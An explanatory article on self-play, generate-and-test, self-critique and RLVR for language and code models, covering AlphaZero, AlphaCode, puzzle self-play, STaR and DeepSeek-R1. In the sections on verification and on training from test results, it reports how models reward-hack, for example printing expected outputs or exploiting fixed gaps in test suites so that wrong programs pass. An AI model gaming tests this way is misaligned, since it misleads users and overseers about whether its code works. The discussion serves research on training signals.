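# Self-play beyond games: debate, self-critique and generate-and-test as training signals for language and code models

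## What self-play supplies in games and what language and code lack

Self-play trains a program by having it practise against a copy of itself. The copy improves whenever the program does, so the practice gets harder, and nobody has to supply examples of good play. In 2017 the method produced programs that beat the best existing ones at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Researchers have since looked for something similar for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that self-play is attractive because it offers a way to make models from computing power alone, without data.

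### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, starts learning with a neural network that has random settings and no knowledge of the game except the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value, a single number that estimates how the game will end. The program improves on this first estimate with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the position. The search favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has seldom tried. The program then converts the number of times the search went through each move into new probabilities, which usually pick out much stronger moves than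 the network's original ones. It uses these probabilities to choose a move, does the same for the other side with the same network, and continues until the game ends.

The rules now give a result, *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program attaches this result to every position in the game, and training pulls the network's two outputs towards better targets. It minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

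where *v* is the network's value, **p** its move probabilities and **π** the probabilities from the search. The first term moves the value towards the actual result. The second moves the network's guesses towards what the search found, and the last keeps the network's settings θ from growing large. The updated network guides the next round of games, where the search starts from better guesses and so finds better moves.

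AlphaZero's training depends heavily on search, which gives the network something stronger than itself to imitate. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports the size of this advantage for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. Its final network was rated at 3,055 Elo points without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

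An earlier run of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

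### Opponent, tasks and referee

This loop works in games partly because the learner always has an opponent of equal strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were less bad, whereas a learner playing a copy of itself can win or lose. Games also supply endless fresh tasks, since better play leads to positions that weaker play never reached. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) describes this as a curriculum that changes along with the learner and is in principle unbounded.

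The third thing games supply is a way to decide the winner that is never wrong. Scoring a finished Go board takes no skill at Go, so the result is correct even when the play is too advanced for any person to assess. This is the hardest of the three to find outside games.

Self-play also comes with a mathematical guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play algorithms for these games converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A program can therefore train only against itself and still have this guarantee against unfamiliar opponents.

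The guarantee fails once the players have to cooperate. Success then depends on sharing conventions with a partner, and many different conventions work equally well between copies of the same program. The clearest example from Bakhtin and colleagues is language, since two agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. They also cite DORA, an earlier program for the board game Diplomacy. Without human data, it reached superhuman play in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game it did well among copies of itself and poorly with anyone else. Their remedy was to penalise a program for straying too far from a model of human play, which requires the human data that self-play was meant to avoid.

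Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) point out in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that most language tasks are partly or fully cooperative. A user who asks for a program, for example, benefits when the model writes one that works. Many language tasks have no second player. Having two copies of a model argue over a question turns it into a zero-sum contest, but self-play's guarantee would then cover only winning the judge's verdict, and the judge may be wrong.

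### What stands in for the missing parts

Each family of methods for language and code replaces one part of the game. Generate-and-test replaces the referee with automatic tests. A model samples many candidate answers and the tests filter out the failures, as in DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode. Task-setting replaces the supply of positions with a proposer that invents problems for a solver. Self-critique and debate replace the referee with argument. In self-critique, a critic looks for faults in an answer. In debate, proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, two debaters attack each other's answers before a judge.

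| | Opponent | Source of tasks | Referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | a copy of itself | positions reached in play | the rules |
| Generate-and-test | none | usually people | tests |
| Task-setting | the proposer, in part | the proposer | running code, or agreement among answers |
| Self-critique | the critic | usually people | the model's own judgement |
| Debate | a copy with the opposing case | usually people | a judge, human or model |

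Not all of these methods are self-play in the strict sense, which requires the opponent, partner or task-setter to be a copy of the model, so that the challenge changes as the model improves. Generate-and-test does not meet that condition. Task-setting meets it when the proposer is a copy that keeps learning, and debate meets it when both debaters train. Self-critique meets it only if the critic also keeps training.

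Researchers use the term "self-play" more loosely. The survey of self-play in *SPADE* (2026) includes models that grade their own outputs and "prover-verifier games", in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Sutskever used the term more narrowly, telling Patel that debate, prover-verifier training and models acting as judges are "not exactly self-play", though he considered them a related adversarial setup. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play work targets code and mathematics, where automatic verifiers exist.

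### When checking is easier than solving

A substitute referee is useful only if checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the standard example of Sudoku, where filling the grid takes many attempts but checking a full grid is trivial.

In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was much easier to check than to find. The conjecture says that a map built from polynomials has an inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere. The counterexample is a map in three variables whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao called the verification extremely quick in *A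 digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He counted 1,299 coefficients that have to cancel, against 120 free ones in a general polynomial of that degree, and thought brute force highly unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated their machine-checked verification the same day as the announcement.

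Some answers are harder to check than to propose. Wei notes that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether that diet is good for people in general. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do.

Preparation can make answers easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests makes a program nearly as easy to check, but somebody has to write the tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once a specification exists, and that any weakness in the specification then becomes part of what counts as correct. This seems right, and it largely explains why code is less like Go than it looks. Even with a perfect checker, finding a solution still takes search.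 *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can in principle be turned into a solver by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether such searches can in general be avoided.

When there is no automatic check, a model may have to check itself. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this can help. It defines the generation-verification gap as the increase in the average quality of a model's answers when they are filtered or reweighted by the model's own scores. If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of those it accepts are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. On school and competition mathematics, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or less under nearly every way of eliciting the scores. Larger models did better, but most models showed no gain on information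 retrieval. Repeated training on self-filtered answers also shrank the gap to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's capacity. The models tested are now old, but the shrinking gap is a more serious problem for an AlphaZero-like loop, because the rules of Go keep providing correct results however long training continues.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, suggest why factual recall behaves oddly. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. Neither ability appeared with too little training, and the two usually converged with enough, so recognition was usefully ahead of production only at intermediate amounts of training. When the researchers changed a fact, the models learned to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one, which makes a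 model in that state unreliable at checking its own answers.

### Turning a verdict into training

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, the system that chooses actions, by scoring its choices with a number called the *reward*. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier sets the reward by running code, comparing the answer with a known one or checking a formal proof. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acting as judge sets the reward.

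A raw score is hard to interpret without an estimate of the score expected on that task. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to make this estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes less computation. It samples a group of answers to the same task and uses their average reward as the estimate. Each answer's credit is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

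Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task and two pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each program's credit is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for a passing program and −0.58 for a failing one. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a program gets the same credit, so a sensible line in a failing program is penalized too. If only one program had passed, its credit would have been about +2.65, so each success affects training more when successes are rare.

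If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out. Tasks must therefore suit the current model's ability, as an evenly matched opponent does in a game, and be neither hopeless nor easy. Yoshiyama and colleagues build this requirement into their proposer's reward, 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer receives 1 for a task solved half the time, 0.5 for the two-in-eight task above, and 0 for a task the solver always or never solves.

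Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reinforcement learning stage (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025). It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same task to favour the one marked as better, without a separate reward model.

All of these methods train a model to get favourable verdicts, even when those verdicts are wrong. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the intended task better, as when a program prints the outputs the tests expect without computing them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier in this way, corrupting both its own training and any choice of tasks based on its success rate. Go does not have this problem because its rules define what counts as a win.

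Pass@k, a common measure of what a model can do under repeated sampling, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Pass@k then counts the problem as solved, even if nobody could have told which of the ten answers to submit.

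## How AlphaCode filters a million programs down to ten

In a typical programming contest, entrants have about three hours to write programs that solve five to ten problems. A server runs each submission on a large set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all, which gives code something close to the referee in Go. The rules penalize failed submissions to discourage guessing. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) presented the first AI system that could compete with human entrants. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem, discarded nearly all of them and submitted at most ten.

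*Backspace* is a medium-difficulty problem from the contest website Codeforces. It gives two strings of letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* one letter at a time but may press the Backspace key in place of any letter, and the program has to decide whether the result can be *t*. The problem statement AlphaCode had to work with includes an example test with four pairs of strings and their correct answers: yes, no, no, yes. The hidden tests contain over a hundred more cases, many with much longer strings.

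AlphaCode solved *Backspace* with a program that compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it drops two letters from *s*, because pressing Backspace in place of a letter also deletes the one before it.

### What the model learned from

The model first learned to predict 715 GB of code from GitHub, written in twelve programming languages. A small version that skipped this stage solved at most half as many contest problems.

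Li and colleagues then trained the model on CodeContests, a dataset they built from contest archives. It has 13,328 training problems, each with hundreds of programs people had submitted. All of the training data is older than the evaluation problems, so the model could not have seen their solutions. To check this, the researchers tried one stored solution from every training problem on the evaluation problems and solved none of them. When they divided the problems at random instead of by date, the same method solved 4.1%.

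Many of the human submissions were wrong, including 73% of those in C++. AlphaCode learned from these too, through *value conditioning*. During training, a line above each problem labeled the program that followed as correct or incorrect. When the model later wrote programs, that line always read "correct".

The training also used GOLD, a form of reinforcement learning that works on existing data. Ordinary training pushes the model towards every token of every human solution with equal weight. GOLD gives more weight to tokens that the model already considers likely. If *P* is the model's probability for a token, AlphaCode's version uses the weight

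max(√*P*, 0.05)

A token with a probability of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.0001 gets the minimum, 0.05. The model therefore learns mostly from the kinds of solution it is already close to producing. This suits a contest, where a problem may have many different solutions but an entrant needs only one.

All of this training used programs written by people, not AlphaCode's own, and test results were never used to update the model. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaCode does not learn from what its search finds, so making a million attempts does not improve its programming.

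### From a million samples to ten submissions

A model given the same prompt a million times will repeat itself, so AlphaCode varied the prompt. Half of the prompts specified Python and half C++. Each also had a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory", above the problem.

The tags changed which algorithms the model used. On a problem about prime numbers, it wrote 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force", from the same number of samples. But giving each sample a new set of random tags worked slightly better overall than using the problem's true tags, because it made the programs more varied.

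AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement. With the largest model, which had 41 billion parameters (adjustable settings), an average of 0.73% of programs passed, so a million programs would be reduced to about 7,300.

Most problem statements have only one or two example tests, and these can be easy to pass by luck. In *Backspace*, a program that guessed yes or no at random would get all four answers right one time in sixteen. The share of programs that pass the example tests also varies widely between problems. On about 8% of problems, none of a million programs passed.

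Many of the 7,300 remaining programs used the same algorithm written in slightly different ways, so submitting ten at random would have wasted attempts. A second model, trained to write test inputs from problem descriptions, produced 50 new inputs, and AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on them. It then grouped programs that printed the same outputs into clusters.

The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, and some inputs violated the problem's constraints. The inputs were still sufficient for clustering, which only required separating programs that behaved differently.

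AlphaCode submitted one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, until it had a correct answer or had used its ten attempts. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many ways while correct ones tend to produce the same outputs. Ranking by cluster size is in effect a vote among the model's own programs, so if the model makes the same mistake often enough, programs with that mistake can form the largest cluster and be submitted first.

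### What a tenfold increase in samples buys

Li and colleagues measured the whole process with *n@k*, the percentage of problems a system solves when it writes *k* programs and submits *n* of them. Their main measure was 10@k. With no limit on submissions, *n@k* becomes pass@k, the percentage the system would solve with perfect selection.

The 41-billion-parameter model had these 10@k results on the 117 problems of the validation set, which the researchers used to compare versions of the system:

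| Programs written per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Example tests and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Each step to the right uses ten times as many samples as the one before and adds a few percentage points to the solve rate. The solve rate is roughly *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *k*, where *k* is the number of samples, so it forms a straight line when *k* is on a logarithmic scale. With clustering, *b* averages 4.4 points per tenfold increase.

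Each tenfold increase in samples brings another group of problems within reach, probably because problems differ enormously in how often a sampled program is correct. If one sample in 200 is correct, a thousand samples will almost certainly include a solution, but a problem where one in 200,000 is correct needs far more.

Generating more programs soon becomes impractical. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase, solving half of the validation problems would take about four billion programs per problem. The real number would probably be higher, since the last increase in the table added only 2.4 points. Even at the existing scale, the researchers assumed in their contest simulation that 7,500 of Google's AI chips would run for the whole contest.

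Using a better model is a more efficient way to raise the solve rate than drawing more samples. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples, so they could reach a given solve rate with far fewer.

In tests on a one-billion-parameter version with 1,000 samples, training on the right-or-wrong labels raised the solve rate from 6.8% to 10.6%, and adding GOLD raised it to 12.4%. With a million samples, the two together added less than two points. Clustering did nothing at 1,000 samples but added about four points at a million, when there were many more programs left after filtering to choose from.

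Evidence suggests that AlphaCode uses the problem description and doesn't just spend its many attempts trying every common algorithm. On a selection of problems, 17.1% of the smaller model's programs were correct. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions to require the opposite, only 0.1% still solved the original problems. In a separate test, simpler descriptions raised the share of correct programs from 3.0% to 15.7%, so a good part of the difficulty lay in understanding the problem.

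### Correct programs that never get submitted

Filtering was essential. When Li and colleagues chose ten programs at random from the full set, generating more programs did not raise the solve rate. Even with filtering and clustering, the solve rate stayed well below what perfect selection from the same programs would have achieved.

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, combining the 41-billion-parameter model with a smaller one. It submitted the programs after the contests had ended and simulated the time penalties. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months.

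The researchers then repeated the selection twice, using the same programs in a different order and new inputs for clustering, and allowed more than ten submissions. In the first selection, AlphaCode had failed in ten attempts to solve a problem with a difficulty rating of 800, the lowest on the scale. The second time it submitted 345 wrong programs before a correct one, and the third time only seven. The model could clearly solve this problem, but whether it submitted a correct program within ten attempts was largely luck.

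The hardest problem AlphaCode solved, rated 1800, took 91 wrong submissions before a correct one. Without the limit of ten submissions per problem, its average finish improved to the top 48.8%, but it needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4.

### When wrong programs pass the tests

The Codeforces trial used the site's own judge, but for the CodeContests results Li and colleagues had to supply the tests themselves. The tests they could collect were poor. Codeforces does not show the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters, so many of the most demanding ones were missing.

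To see how much this mattered, the researchers picked 50 problems that the one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. Of the programs accepted under the original tests, 62% were wrong.

The researchers made more tests by altering existing inputs. They raised or lowered numbers at random, swapped or changed characters, and flipped bits in binary inputs. The new inputs had no known correct outputs, so the researchers ran 30 correct human solutions on each input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to 204. They also removed problems with too few tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer, because a program could pass those tests by always printing "YES".

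After these changes, two of the 50 accepted programs sampled (4%) were wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. Another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's time limits, and CodeContests still counted them as solved. The solve rates in the table above are therefore higher than a real contest judge would have given.

Older benchmarks had similar problems. The researchers found that 30% of accepted programs were wrong on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 60% on APPS, a larger collection that includes contest problems.

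Weak tests are a bigger problem when a model writes many programs. If a wrong program has a one-in-100,000 chance of passing, about ten will pass when a model writes a million, while a model that writes only one will almost never get a wrong program through. The fix for weak tests requires 30 correct solutions, so it works only for problems that people have already solved. AlphaCode could not use it on a new contest problem and had to rely on the example tests and the vote among clusters.

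### AlphaCode 2

DeepMind kept the same basic design for AlphaCode 2 but replaced the models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the new system used several versions of Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model, trained further with GOLD on about 30 million human programs. It again wrote up to a million programs per problem. The example tests removed about 95% of them and left an average of 50,000, far more than remained in the original system. AlphaCode 2 then kept the ten largest clusters. Another Gemini model estimated how likely each program was to be correct and chose the best from each cluster, whereas the original system had chosen arbitrarily.

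On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% within ten attempts, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants, while the original had beaten 46%. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match what the original achieved with a million, which fits the earlier finding that improving the model helps far more than drawing more samples. The team still considered the system too expensive to run at scale.

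### Programming contests in late 2026

AI systems now beat the best human entrants in several major contests. They improved quickly. In 2024, an OpenAI system built for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for high school students, narrowly missed a medal. A year later, The Decoder reported, a general-purpose OpenAI model won gold, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

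The following month, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Breuer (2025) reported in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's Gemini solved one problem there that no university team solved.

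The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan bring together some of the world's strongest competitive programmers. In an exhibition match at the 2026 finals, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and finished ahead of every human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

AtCoder also runs contests where programs compete to find the best answer they can and no exact solution is expected. A human narrowly beat OpenAI's model in that division of the 2025 finals, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI has since won a regular AtCoder contest of this kind against 804 people, spending $1,300 on computing, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming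 Contest*.

Mass sampling is still used, though on a smaller scale. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that attempted the IOI problems during the contest in August 2026. The system scored 535.4 points out of 600. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). NVIDIA's run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it. It followed the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions, but used up to 760 high-end processors.

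The NVIDIA system works in rounds. In each of the first four, the model writes 200 programs for a problem and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible. The IOI awards points for solving parts of a problem, so the judge's scores show which parts are still unsolved. The system puts these scores and three earlier programs into the next prompt.

In the fifth and final round, the model writes 1,000 programs, code to generate test inputs, and a script to score the results. The system then submits the ten highest-scoring programs. This resembles AlphaCode's method, except that the model-written scoring script replaces the vote among clusters.

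Choosing the right programs is still difficult. Ficek and colleagues tested an earlier version of their system on the 2025 IOI problems. If it could have submitted all 200 of its first programs and kept the best result on each part, it would have scored 505 points. The ten it chose scored 344. After five rounds with the judge's feedback, it reached 502. When a program was rejected, AlphaCode simply tried the next one, so using feedback is probably the more important advance on its design.

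The NVIDIA system writes 1,800 programs per problem, compared with AlphaCode's million, but it generates far more tokens for each one. Its model averaged about 84,000 tokens per answer on the 2025 problems, most of them presumably reasoning before the final program. AlphaCode's programs were limited to 768 tokens each and included no reasoning. At its average answer length, the NVIDIA system generates about 150 million tokens per problem, while AlphaCode generated at most 768 million.

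The strongest general-purpose models can sometimes do without repeated sampling. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, describes a test on a Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved five days earlier. Each model had one attempt and no internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes, and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5.

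The testers compared these programs with a slow but reliable program on 10,000 small cases and found no errors. On six larger cases, which the slow program could not handle, the two models' programs gave the same answers. The testers did not submit the programs to Codeforces.

A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no solution. The testers had switched off its tools, but after about seven minutes it returned a command that would have written a slow, exhaustive program to check its idea on the example tests.

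## Training on programs that pass their tests

AlphaCode was not trained on the programs that passed its tests. Training the model on them is an obvious improvement. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) did this in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, and had the model write the problems too. They were inspired by AlphaZero and called the method self-play.

### Puzzles that check their own answers

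Contest problems are hard to mass-produce because each one needs a clear description and a good set of tests. Haluptzok and colleagues used *programming puzzles* instead. A puzzle is a short Python function, `f`, and a solution is another function, `g`, whose output makes `f` return True. OpenAI's programming model Codex wrote this simple one:

```python
def f(c: int):
    return c + 50000 == 174653
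```

The solution returns 174653 − 50000. A more interesting puzzle requires a palindrome containing "Hello", "there" and "you!" exactly 4,600 times each. Codex solved it by writing out 4,600 copies of each word and then appending the whole string in reverse. The reversed words, such as "olleH", don't affect the count.

An answer to a puzzle is correct by definition if `f` returns True, so a wrong answer cannot pass. Puzzles can still be extremely hard, since factoring a very large number can be written as one.

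The researchers began with 155 human-written puzzles and repeated four steps:

1. The model reads a random selection of the human puzzles, without solutions, and continues the list with new ones. A filter removes duplicates, code that Python cannot parse, and trivial puzzles, such as those that ask for an integer and accept one between −10 and 100. About half of the new puzzles fail this filter.
2. The model reads five worked examples and makes 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle.
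3. The Python interpreter runs every attempt, with a limit of one second. The researchers keep up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest.
4. They *fine-tune* the model on the surviving puzzles and solutions, which means training it further on this smaller, specialized collection. The updated model then writes the next batch of puzzles.

The researchers ran two rounds with GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. Each model produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs in the first round and a million in the second. Codex also produced a million pairs, but they could not fine-tune Codex, so they used its data to train the GPT-Neo models.

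The test was a separate set of 228 human-written puzzles. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, had these pass@100 results:

| Training data | Puzzles solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 checked solutions to human puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million pairs of its own, checked | 20.6% |
| 1 million Codex pairs, unchecked | 21.5% |
| 1 million Codex pairs, checked | 38.2% |

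Training on its own checked output nearly tripled the model's score, which was almost as good as training on unchecked output from Codex, a much stronger programming model. Checking the Codex output raised the score by another 17 points, but the checked puzzles were also shorter because unsolved puzzles were excluded.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model improved to 15.4% even when it trained on checked puzzles from a model about one-twentieth its size. It probably had little to learn from the smaller model's programming. Much of the gain must therefore have come from the interpreter's filtering or from practice with the puzzle format.

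The second round used 40 times as much data as the first but added little, and the researchers stopped there because of the cost. One likely reason for the small gain is that the proposer only imitated the human examples, and nothing in its training pushed it towards harder or more useful puzzles. Absolute Zero, covered in the next section, does reward its proposer for difficulty.

The interpreter also cannot check whether a puzzle makes sense. One generated puzzle was to find triangles with a given perimeter, but it called the perimeter a "side" and mentioned variables that did not exist. A solution to a puzzle like this still counts as correct and enters the training data.

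### Sample, check, train, repeat

The loop also works outside puzzles and code. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already used it in *STaR* to teach a model to reason in words. Their dataset had questions and correct answers, but only a few example explanations. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on it, and had the fine-tuned model try all the questions again. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising, fine-tuning from the original model each time to avoid overfitting.

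In this loop, a model never trains on a question it cannot answer, so it mostly practices what it can already do. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this weakness by showing the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asking for reasoning that led there. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had produced it unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions with five options about everyday life, the base model GPT-J scored 36.6% when given a few worked examples. The basic loop raised this to 68.8%, and adding the hints raised it to 72.5%. Training the same model on the answers alone, with no reasoning, gave 60.0%. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers.

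The loop needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. The loop also works less well when wrong reasoning can produce a right answer, as on questions with five choices, where a blind guess is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied answers to collect more successes, but this added more correct answers with bad reasoning and produced worse models.

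### Reinforcement learning on test results

STaR is close to a simple form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because discarding a wrong answer is the same as giving it no weight. GRPO also trains on wrong answers, making them less likely.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through RLVR without human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another, assigned mechanically, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

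R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The finished R1 model, which also trained on examples that people had edited for readability, reached a Codeforces rating of 2029, compared with an estimated 1238 for AlphaCode. R1's rating was higher than that of about 96% of human competitors.

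R1's training is not self-play, because people supplied the questions and there was no opponent. The coding part used 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real projects.

DeepSeek did not have the official tests for many contest problems, so it used one of its earlier models to write programs that generated new ones. The team used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that incorrect submissions failed.

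The team avoided using a trained model to score reasoning because it had found that training on such scores tends to lead to reward hacking in long runs. It used one for general chat, where no automatic check exists, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek publicly released its models and method, and other researchers soon began applying the method to their own models and to other subjects. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning researcher, said that R1 had "kick-started a revolution" (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

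R1 improved little at everyday software engineering. Running the tests for a large project takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), software engineering tasks are now a major source of synthetic training data for coding models.

A typical task starts from a bug report and the change that fixed the bug. A program separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its earlier, broken state. The model then tries to fix the bug, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass.

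### How wrong passes become training data

Unlike puzzles, ordinary tests sometimes accept incorrect programs. When correct programs are rare, incorrect ones can make up a large share of the training data even if only a small fraction of them pass.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for a hard problem and 1% of them are right. Suppose also that every right program passes the tests, along with 1% of the wrong ones. The tests then pass 100 right programs and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the programs kept for training are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of programs that are right and *a* is the share of wrong programs that pass, the share of kept programs that are right is

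*p* / (*p* + *a*(1 − *p*))

The same tests do much better on easier problems and much worse on harder ones:

| Programs that are right | Right programs kept | Wrong programs kept | Share of kept programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The data is therefore least reliable on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

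What happens next depends on whether the errors are random. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, whatever its mistake, reinforcement learning copes well. A wrong program earns 0.01 on average and a right one earns 1, so training still strongly favors the right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general rule. Errors multiply the learning signal by

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that fail. In this example *J* is 0.99, so almost nothing is lost.

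Experiments support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models learned to code while researchers randomly flipped test results, with new errors each time a problem came up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that models can tolerate random errors in up to 15% of results with little loss.

Real tests, however, make the same errors every time. If a test suite doesn't include an empty input, a program that fails only on empty inputs will always pass. For such programs ρ⁺ is 1, which makes *J* zero, so training doesn't favor correct programs over ones with this mistake. If training raised the probability of every passing program in the example by the same factor, the model would end up passing every test but solving the problem only half the time.

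The result could easily be worse than half. A trick that exploits a common weakness in tests can earn rewards on many problems, while a correct solution usually works for only one, so the model gets far more practice at the trick than at any single solution. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* does not cover this case, because the verifier errors it studies are random and give a model no fixed weakness to exploit.

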